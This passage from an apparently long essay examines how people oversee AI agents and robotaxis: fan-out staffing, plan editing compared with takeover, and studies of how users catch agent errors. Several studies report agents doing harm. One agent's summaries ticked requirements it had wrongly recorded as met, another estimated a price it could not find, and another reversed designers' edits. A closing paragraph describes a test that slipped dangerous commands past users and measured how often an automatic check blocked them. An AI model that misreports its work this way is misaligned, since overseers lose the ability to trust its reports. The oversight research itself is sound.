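She has only one whole share to give. The number of such agents she can serve is therefore one divided by that share:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "plus one" is the agent she is helping at the moment. The others are those she can help, one after another, while the first works alone. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to study how a person's free time could support a team of robots. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that an engineer can raise fan-out by making the agents work longer without help or by making each interaction shorter.

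In a made-up example, each computer-use agent works for ten minutes before it needs help. Editing its plan takes a person one minute, while taking over and doing the step herself takes four. The fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11 for plan edits and 10/4 + 1 = 3.5 for takeovers, so she could serve eleven agents by editing plans but only three by taking over.

The gap is much narrower under more realistic assumptions. Whichever method she uses, she first has to work out what the agent was doing and what went wrong. If that takes two minutes, the interaction times become three and six minutes. An edit can also fail. Suppose every takeover works, but the agent gets stuck again within a minute after half of the edits, which brings its average neglect time after an edit down to 5.5 minutes.

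| Illustrative assumptions | Fan-out with plan edits | Fan-out with takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correction alone takes time | 11 | 3.5 |
| Two minutes to understand the problem, added to both | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Half of the plan edits also fail after a minute | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Plan edits lose almost all their advantage in the last row. So an operator's load depends at least as much on how quickly she understands a problem and how often her corrections work as on how much she has to type.

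The number of cars one operator can help also depends on whether she has to stay and watch. In the simulated session that Le Large and colleagues timed, watching lengthened the operator's work from 30 seconds to 47. If each car needed her every ten minutes, she could serve about 21 cars without having to watch and about 14 if she had to.

Even these numbers are probably too high. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) notes that the usual calculation describes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and false alarms don't count. Real operators respond to false alarms. They also check on agents that are doing fine, because they can't tell in advance how long an agent will keep working without help.

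The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced and fill every minute of the operator's day. If all eleven agents in the first row of the table ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes before the operator starts its one-minute edit.

### Four requests at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested what happens when requests arrive together. They had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. In each trial, one to four cars sent requests for help at the same moment, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The participants were 24 years old on average, played video games for about 13 hours a week and had no experience of remote operation.

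Every participant tried waypoint guidance, trajectory guidance (drawing a line by dragging the mouse) and collaborative planning (choosing from up to three paths), which the study calls path planning. Colley and colleagues count all three as remote assistance, even trajectory guidance, because the cars always handled starting, stopping and collision avoidance.

| Method | Workload (lower is better) | Usability, out of 100 |
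| --- | --- | --- |
| Path planning | 6.1 | 82.5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 8.0 | 65.2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 9.7 | 58.5 |

The workload score, an average of participants' ratings on 20-point scales, rose across all three methods from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants missed more requests as the number grew, and misses rose steeply at four requests with trajectory guidance. Cars stood waiting for attention the least with path planning and the most with trajectory guidance.

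This fits the fan-out formula, because the less help each car needed, the sooner the participant could move on to the next one. To get a car through the road works at the default zoom, a participant had to choose a path at least three times, set waypoints seven times or draw a line ten times.

The test was easy for path planning, however, because the software always offered at least one good path. When a car meets an unusual obstacle, the software may offer no usable path, so Colley and colleagues suggest path planning as the default and waypoints as a fallback. They also deliberately left out latency, and no participant drove a car directly. The study therefore compares only forms of advice and cannot show how many more cars a person can handle by advising than by driving.

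The researchers suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range, and that two may be ideal because, they say, satisfaction peaked there. The claim about two is doubtful, because lower scores mean more satisfaction on their scale, and by their reported averages people were less satisfied with two requests than with one. Good results over two minutes are also weak evidence of how people would do over a whole shift.

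### Waymo's staff and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The company does not disclose its official ratio, and this one is approximate because some of the vehicles will have been parked or charging.

A ratio of 43 cars per person is plausible if requests are short. If each took ten seconds of a person's time, 70 people working without a pause could serve 3,000 cars that each asked for help about every seven minutes. Waymo sends each request to someone in a common pool who is free and certified for that type of request, rather than assigning each assistant a particular group of cars. Pooling is a sensible way to handle a burst of requests from one street, because they can be spread across everyone on duty.

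On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to a Waymo statement quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some blocked other Waymos.

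The total work looks manageable. Even if the cars had asked about all 7,000 signals, at ten seconds each, 70 people could have answered in about 17 minutes. The staffing figure is from February and may not hold for December, and the same people were also serving other cities. Still, this estimate suggests that many requests came within a short time, that each took far longer than ten seconds, or that the system was too slow to route requests to the right people.

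Smith had suspected the last of these before Waymo gave its explanation. Smith thinks companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they receive more than they can handle, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. For example, if one stuck robotaxi is blocking three others, a first-come, first-served queue could assign an assistant to a car that cannot move until someone helps the car in front.

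Zoox has a different safeguard. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce demand by making fewer robotaxis available, as well as call in more people or move sessions to another centre. Limiting new trips would help most early in an outage, before the cars already on the road got stuck.

Computer-use agents could easily fail together too. If an airline redesigns its booking page overnight, every agent that uses the page may get stuck on the same button the next morning. A staffing estimate based on fan-out from an ordinary week would be far too low that day. A person taking direct control would have to fix the agents one by one, but she could write a goal-level correction once and send it to every agent with the same problem. It would be safer to test the correction on one agent first, because a wrong instruction would spread just as fast.

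## Editing plans and taking over in computer-use agents

A person can edit an agent's plan only if the agent writes the plan down and then works from it. An agent can also act without following a written plan, choosing each action from the task, the latest screenshot and its record of earlier actions. If such an agent mentions a plan, editing that text may not change its next click.

For a plan to be editable, the agent has to write its steps as a list, show the list to the person and track which step it is on. If the person changes a step, the agent updates the list it is working from. It then looks at the screen again and works out how to reach the changed step from there, because the earlier steps may have left it on the wrong page.

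*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an early design, puts such a plan into a document for scientific researchers. The researcher and the agent write the plan together and divide the steps between them, and the document shows who is doing what and how far they have got. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) points out that once work begins, Cocoa's agent does not hand steps to the researcher on its own initiative or replan when something goes wrong. The Magentic-UI system does both.

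### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that runs several agents as a team. A lead agent called the Orchestrator writes the plan and assigns steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files. It can also assign steps to the user. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent or user who will do it.

The steps of a Magentic-UI plan are ordinary sentences. A plan written as a computer program could include loops and branches, but most users would find it hard to edit. The user can rewrite a step directly, describe the change she wants in a message, or ask for a new plan. The agents start work when she accepts the plan.

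The Orchestrator stores the number of the current step, i, and repeats the same loop until the task is finished:

1. It assesses whether step i is complete, whether the plan still works, and what should happen next.
2. If the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
3. If step i is complete, it moves on to step i + 1, or gives its final answer if there are no steps left.
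4. If work remains, it sends the next instruction to the right agent.

The user can pause the work at any time to change the upcoming steps or to use the agent's browser herself. The Orchestrator asks her for help only after the other agents have failed or when the task is unclear.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help improves Magentic-UI's results on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to browse, read files or run code. The agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Another language model played the user. It could comment on the plan, reply when the Orchestrator asked for help, and supply the final answer if the Orchestrator gave none. It had no tools, so it could not take over the browser.

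Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 42.6% when o4-mini, a stronger model, simulated the user. It did best, at 51.9%, when the weaker GPT-4o simulated the user but had a human-written solution plan for each task. The Orchestrator asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the o4-mini user and 10% with the GPT-4o user that had the plans.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real user could step in at any moment, but that claim is hard to accept. The informed user, whose solution plans often contained the answer, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which alone could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. Real users also rarely have a worked solution. The gain with o4-mini is less open to this objection because that user had no solutions to copy, although it too could answer in the Orchestrator's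 place.

Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They rated its usability a respectable 74.6 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it often.

Seven of the twelve participants described editing the plan before work began, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed it during the run, with mixed success, and three complained that the agent had not applied their changes. Four wanted to correct a finished step and rerun the task from there. Three found it excessive to have to approve the plan again after requesting a change.

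### Plover

An agent can also respond to a small correction by rewriting the whole plan and repeating work it has already done. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, designed their system to prevent this. Plover splits the plan P at time t into completed steps C and pending steps U:

P_t = (C_t, U_t)

A correction may change the pending steps, but the completed ones stay as they are:

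C_t+1 = C_t

Within that limit, Plover's planner can change a single step, a short run of steps or all the remaining steps. It shows the new plan beside the old one, and the user approves it before the agent continues.

The user can edit the steps herself, type an instruction or draw on the screenshot. Drawing helps when "the dropdown on the left" could mean either of two similar menus. All six people who tried an early prototype found drawing more precise than words alone for pointing out a place on the screen.

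Plover also detects when the agent may be stuck by checking whether it keeps repeating the same kinds of action and whether successive screenshots are nearly identical. Either sign alone could be harmless, since a page may load slowly or a second click may work. If both appear, Plover stops the step and proposes a way to recover.

To test how many failures such corrections could fix, Venkatesan and colleagues ran Plover on 38 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had failed. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs and browsers. Working alone, Plover failed 16 tasks and partly completed 10. The first author then repeated those 26 tasks with Plover, correcting it along the way. Plover completed 17, partly completed 6 and failed 3, with an average of 2.04 corrections per task.

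Correcting the agent took less than 15 seconds with a typed instruction, less than 20 with a plan edit and less than 30 with a drawing. These are very short interaction times, as the term is used for fan-out, but they appear to leave out the time spent watching the agent and working out what was wrong.

Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is an upper bound on what plan corrections can achieve, because the user was an expert. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of another try. All 38 tasks were chosen because an agent had failed them, yet Plover completed 12 unaided at the first attempt, so it might have completed some of the other 26 unaided at a second. Running those 26 again without a person would have separated the two effects.

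Plover recovered well from isolated mistakes, such as choosing the wrong menu or misreading a dialogue box. It did much worse when a bad plan had led to a series of further mistakes. This happened in four tasks, including two of the three that Plover never recovered. By then, no single change to the pending steps could fix everything. A user with little time should therefore probably use it to work on the plan before the agent starts.

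### Taking over the browser

When a person hands back control after a takeover, the agent has to look at the screen again, work out which of its remaining steps the person has already done, and decide whether the person's actions mean it should do the rest differently.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CowPilot*, a browser extension that highlights the button or field the agent is about to use and explains why before each action. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent goes ahead. If she rejects the action or pauses the agent, the extension starts logging her own clicks, typing and scrolling so that the agent has a record to work from.

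The raw log of the user's actions contains a lot of irrelevant movement, so a language model converts it into the actions the agent uses, such as "click" and "type", with a short description of each. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives this cleaned-up history together with its own. In one example, the agent could not find a forum about space. The user opened the forum, and the agent then found the right post and opened the comments.

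Three of CowPilot's authors tested it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of shopping sites, forums and other common websites. They used two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
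| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

When CowPilot ran with GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, or about one click per task, and success nearly doubled. But the person had to watch the agent take the rest to know when to step in, so someone who uses CowPilot this way cannot look after a second agent at the same time.

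The result does not show that a person and an agent together do better than a person alone, because the gap between 95% and 89% is fewer than two of the 27 tasks and the testers knew the system well. With Llama, the pair did worse than a person alone, although the person still saved more than half of her steps. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and a person taking over from a stronger agent would presumably have less to fix.

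### Passwords and payments

Companies also offer takeover so that users can keep secrets from the agent. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked in its own browser on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user could take control at any point, and Operator would ask the user to do so for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's staff took control during the launch to enter a credit card number.

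During a takeover, Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered. This is clearly right for passwords, but it is unhelpful when the user takes over to correct a mistake, because the agent gets no record of how she fixed it and has to compare the page before and after the takeover. A designer could offer a private takeover for secrets and a recorded one for corrections.

OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. A year later, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general office work, had a cloud browser, but a task stopped if it needed a login or a payment, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since added a secure login form. The agent pauses at the login page, a separate model checks for signs of fraud, and the user types her password into the form, which the agent cannot read. The agent then continues in the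 account. It asks for confirmation in the chat before it books or pays for anything, and if it gets stuck, it asks her to take over the browser from her phone or computer.

For logins, the secure form has replaced full takeover: the user supplies only the secret, and the agent does the rest. Full takeover remains as a fallback, but it does not always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes could not take over on a Mac because the interface had frozen, but on an iPhone managed to take over and get past a CAPTCHA after several attempts.

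Other companies leave more of these steps to the user. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over for steps such as finalising a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases or creating accounts, whatever the user's settings, so the user has to do both.

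### The wrong date, corrected both ways

The travel agent that typed 06/07 on a site that puts the month first is now comparing fares for 7 June. Suppose its plan is to find outbound flights for 6 July, choose one, find return flights for 10 July, choose one and pay. It has marked the first step as complete, and its user has just noticed the wrong date.

If she edits the plan in a system like Plover, she cannot reopen the completed search, even though it was wrong, but she can add a new step: "This site puts the month first. Search again, picking 6 July from the calendar, and check the date above the results." The agent sees a list of fares on the screen and goes back to the search form. When it reaches the return flight, the reason for the change is still in the plan, so the agent can pick 10 July from the calendar too.

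Her explanation may also help with the next trip, because Magentic-UI can turn a finished task, including the user's messages, into a saved plan for similar tasks. A correction's persistence is how far it continues to shape the agent's later behaviour, and a correction with a written reason has a good chance of persisting.

The drawback is that she has to know why the agent got the date wrong, because repeating the date would not help. If she takes over instead, she can pick 6 July from the calendar and hand back control without noticing the date format.

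The agent now has a corrected page and, in a system like CowPilot, a list of her clicks, but not her reason for the change. If the date field now reads 07/06, an agent that still treats the first number as the day will read it as 7 June. It may conclude that she has moved her trip, or it may change the field back to 06/07. Even if it leaves the field alone, it may make the same mistake with the return date.

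A capable agent could avoid this problem by inferring why the user changed the date. It has the original request, and it can see that the user made the change immediately after it had typed a date. If the results page names the month in words, the reason is easy to work out. But the agent wouldn't have to infer it if the user explained the change, which Magentic-UI asks users to do after they take over. Typing "The month comes first here" takes a few seconds and would also prevent the same mistake with the return flight.

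The record matters less if the problem was confined to one step. After the user opened the forum about space, CowPilot's agent didn't need to know how she had found it. A log of clicks may also be useful as training data.

### Working at the same time

Some people would rather not pause the agent. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The agent built a page piece by piece while the designer watched and could edit anything on it.

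Ten designers tried the first version. They liked seeing the work take shape, and many wanted to join in, for example by adjusting one button to show the agent how the others should look. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them, so it sometimes misread the designers' edits or reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked.

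Son and colleagues then built a second version, CLEO, that separates the person's changes from the agent's. Before each round of work, CLEO checks how the person's changes affect the plan. If she has finished a task the agent was going to do next, it can drop that task. If she has changed the style of something, it can apply the new style elsewhere. If she has copied part of the page to try out an idea, it should leave the copy alone. CLEO updates its plan only when her changes conflict with it or suggest a new direction.

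Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks each and discussed recordings of their work two days later. They made 255 requests in all. While the agent carried out a request, a designer might do several different things:

| What the designer did during the agent's work | Share of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Turned to something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside the agent | 33.7% |
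| Gave new spoken instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

The designers tended to edit the canvas directly when a change was hard to put into words, such as a small adjustment to spacing. They spoke when explaining was easier, and they stopped the agent when they did not know how to help or thought it could not do the task. Watching the agent also gave them ideas, and they often discovered what they wanted only when they saw a half-finished version.

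These shares come from experienced designers who knew that the researchers were interested in how they worked with the agent, and the study did not compare it with an agent that made them wait their turn. Working at the same time is also unusually low-risk in design, because two people can work in different corners of a canvas and either can undo a mistake. Pausing the agent is safer on a booking site, where it might otherwise press "Search" while its user is halfway through changing the date, or press "Pay" before she has finished.

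CLEO's way of tracking what the person does would still be useful for ordinary takeovers, because an agent that resumes work on a web page also has to decide whether the person corrected it, did part of its job or only looked something up.

### Instructions that are too detailed

People who write instructions for an agent can also say too much. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all very experienced with AI tools, to choose a project that would take several months and describe it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system. The participants had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied.

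The version for the AI system averaged 346 words and the version for a colleague 175. For a colleague, participants mostly explained what the project was for and let the colleague decide how to do it. For the AI system, all 16 participants prescribed the outputs in detail, half told it where to look for information, and many set fixed points at which it had to stop and report. Petridis and colleagues compare the first approach to handing over a compass and the second to laying "railway tracks".

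Participants explained that they expected the AI system to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One thought that an AI system told to "use a database" might install a powerful one that would be very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also feared that the system would pick one direction and pursue it without asking.

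Nobody carried out any of the 32 descriptions, so the study is evidence of what people believe about AI systems, not of whether the longer instructions work better. Those beliefs may also be out of date, because participants were writing for models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 and drew on habits formed with even earlier models.

A correction to an agent can be too detailed. An agent told to "click the third fare in the list" will select the wrong flight if the site sorts the list differently the next time it loads, whereas "choose the cheapest fare that arrives before 6 p.m." still works. A very detailed plan edit is like the strict trajectories that some remote operators draw for cars. The agent still performs the actions but can no longer adapt them to what it finds, and the person has done most of the work of a takeover without seeing the result of each click.

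A correction can also fail because it has too little detail and leaves out the fact the agent was missing. The travel agent needs to know the date format and which result to check for, but it can work out the clicks itself.

Participants did not want to have to keep writing detailed instructions to keep the agent on course. Their ideal AI system would question an unclear request at the start, as a good colleague does, and check in when it met a real ambiguity. Petridis and colleagues suggest that it could also produce a rough draft or do a quick test run of the whole task before starting. A test run on the booking site might well have revealed the date format before the agent began comparing fares.

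### What products offer in late 2026

Google's agent in Chrome is closest to the research designs. It presents a plan, and the user checks whether the plan matches her request before she clicks "Start Task". She can click "Take over task" at any time and "Give back task" when she has finished. Google warns that the agent may ask her to take over a step that it could do itself.

Anthropic has moved away from plan approval. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, a user who chooses to approve actions manually first sees a plan listing the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take. She can click "Make changes" to reject the plan and describe what she wants instead. The newer panel, which runs Anthropic's Cowork agent, has no plan to approve. According to Anthropic, the newer panel is now standard on most paid subscriptions, though users can switch back.

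By default, the new Claude in Chrome side panel lets Claude work without asking about each step. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check that compares any consequential action, such as submitting a form, with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Users no longer have to read plans, in which they might have missed an error anyway, but they also lose the list of steps they could have edited, so they have to correct the agent by message.

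Such messages are now common. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that lets users add information to a long-running query without restarting it. GitHub lets programmers redirect its Copilot agent while it is working, queue instructions for later, or explain why they are denying it permission for an action. Users who start a task in Claude's desktop app can steer it from their phones, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

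A message is the easiest goal-level correction to send, but the user may have to watch the agent's next few actions to find out whether it has interpreted the message correctly. Plover instead displays the revised steps and waits for approval.

An automatic check can't fully replace her either. If the request was for 6 July and the travel agent is about to submit a booking for 7 June, a check against the request should block it. But if the form shows the date only as 06/07, a checker that, like the agent, reads the first number as the day will interpret the date as 6 July and let the booking through.

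## How well people judge what to correct

A user who can edit an agent's plan or take over its mouse still has to judge what is wrong and what would fix it. The quality of her oversight is how reliably she notices real errors and issues corrections that fix them without causing new ones. It depends on four steps:

1. noticing that something has gone wrong
2. locating the cause
3. choosing a correction that deals with the cause
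4. expressing the correction so that the agent does what she meant

When the travel agent typed 06/07 and got flights for 7 June, the user could fail to correct it at any step. She might not look at the date. She might see 7 June and conclude that the agent had misunderstood her request, when it had only misread the site's date format. She might discover the format problem but correct only the departure date. Or she might write "swap the dates", and the agent might swap the outbound and return flights instead of the day and month.

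A correction made through the plan usually works only if every step succeeds:

P(fixed) = P(notice) × P(locate) × P(choose) × P(express)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A person who gets each step right 80% of the time fixes 41% of errors. The formula underestimates how often she succeeds by taking over, because she can then fix the page without locating the cause or explaining anything.

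Goal-level correction helps most with finding a wrong intention. If a user wants a direct flight and the plan says to find the cheapest one, she can see the mistake before the agent clicks anything. If she saw only the clicks, she would have to infer the mistake from the filters the agent did not set. But an agent can also act wrongly under a correct plan. For example, the plan on her screen may correctly say "Find outbound flights for 6 July" while the agent searches for flights on 7 June.

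### The school bus in Austin

A driverless car can notice a problem itself and ask a person only for a missing fact. This leaves the person less to do, but a single wrong answer can then cause a violation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into one such answer. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on a street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so approaching drivers had to stop and wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first to stop.

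The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly and identified what it needed to know. It would choose the manoeuvre itself, so the outcome depended on the assistant's one-word answer. An assistant who had to draw a path past the bus would have looked at the street for longer and might have seen the stop arms.

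The question also combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If the car had asked them separately, a "No" to the first might have conflicted with the car's own detection of a bus and given it a reason to ask again. The car could reject advice, but that ability did not help here.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty car waiting a little longer. A company could therefore require a second person to confirm a "No". If each person were wrong once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But both would be looking at the same video, so a poor or outdated picture could mislead them together. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered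 as they did.

The cars' software is also part of this problem. Waymo had already recalled its cars over a defect that could make them pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the repair was adequate, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete.

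### Errors in finished work

Computer-use agents often finish a task without asking the user anything, so users have to find any errors themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find such errors with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

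In the first study, participants supervised the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks all at once. Ten of the twelve completed attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes gave a wrong answer. Six times, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

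The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The ranking is tentative because each type of summary was tested on different tasks, with only about 24 judgements of wrong answers per type.

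For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the agent's full record, and compared it with the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a negligible difference in such a small study. They took less time to correctly reject an answer with the new display, 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

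The green ticks on the checklist may be to blame. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Such a checklist can help users navigate a long record, but it is not independent evidence that the work is right.

Programmers have a similar problem with code that passes its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults, even though the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

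Participants with advanced knowledge of the programming language fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure also briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

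### Helping with the plan or with the actions

These studies tested whether people could judge an agent's work, while *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happened when people changed it. The researchers assigned 248 people to four groups, which used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit its plan before it started, one could correct its actions as it worked, and one could do both.

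People who helped with the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. People who helped with the actions saw each one before the agent performed it. They could approve it, ask for another attempt, or specify the action themselves, which is close to taking over for a single step.

The benefit depended on where the fault was. The table gives the share of participants in each group whose task ended correctly:

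| Task | Main fault | No help | Help with actions | Help with plan | Help with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency twice | One step of the plan contained two transactions | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Change an alarm | Almost none | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
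| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Correcting its actions could not add the missing transaction. In the Japan task, editing the plan could not help because the plan was already right.

The original plan for the alarm task was perfect, and people who tried to correct it made it worse. The same happened in the other two tasks that started with perfect plans. Average plan quality in these three tasks fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on the researchers' five-point scale.

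He and colleagues conclude that helping with the actions brings more consistent benefits than helping with the plan. Their results support this only weakly, because helping with the actions produced a clear improvement in just one task and the averages for the four groups did not differ significantly. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and participants could not change the plan once the agent had started work. Current systems often let users go back to the plan after seeing an action fail, and those users might do better than any of the four groups.

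A more lasting finding is that a perfect plan doesn't guarantee the right outcome. Of the 717 runs that had one, 235 still failed. In about half of these, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, as the travel agent did with its date. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a user who checks only the plan will miss them.

### Anchoring on a plausible plan

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. A written plan is an obvious anchor because it is tidy and covers most of the request. A reader can easily look for flaws in its steps instead of asking what she would have done herself.

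In the study by He and colleagues, the unedited currency plan never worked, but between 80% and 89% of the people who had to use it as it was said they trusted it to produce the right result. One participant admitted leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine", although a couple clearly needed changes.

Experienced developers also rely on plans. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits in advance, working out plans with them, watching them work, and reviewing the results. They put a lot of effort into plans and reviews but rarely watched, partly because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

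When they reviewed the result, many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the outcome, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is how hidden faults were missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

None of this proves anchoring. People may trust a plan because checking it is tedious, or because they don't know enough to find the flaw. A test could ask some people to write down their own plan before seeing the agent's, and compare how many errors they found with how many others found without doing so. Writing a plan first may also be a useful precaution. If the traveller notes "out 6 July, back 10 July, direct" before she reads the agent's plan, she can check the booking against her own note.

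### Putting a correction into words

The developers also had trouble with the last of the four steps. Some over-explained simple things, such as which programming language to use, because they did not know what the agent would assume. One compared writing a prompt for a complicated change to composing a coherent story in 15 seconds.

When an agent kept misunderstanding during planning, another developer gave up on describing the solution and wrote the central piece of code by hand. Similarly, the designers who shared a canvas with CLEO adjusted spacing themselves. Takeover has an advantage in these cases because people can often do something more easily than they can describe it.

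Correcting an agent in words seems especially difficult once it has started a task. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent did not get back on track even when given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The interviews took place in summer 2025, and newer agents probably follow mid-task corrections better, but knowing what to write is less likely to have become easier.

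### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before each risky action. Users who see dozens of similar requests a day begin to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or lack of time rather than growing trust in the agent.

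Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may examine plans more carefully than single commands, which would be a substantial point in favour of goal-level correction. The rates could also differ because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, while almost any plan leaves something to improve. The percentages alone don't show how carefully people review what they approve.

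To measure how well people judge what to correct, researchers have to know the right answer in advance. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

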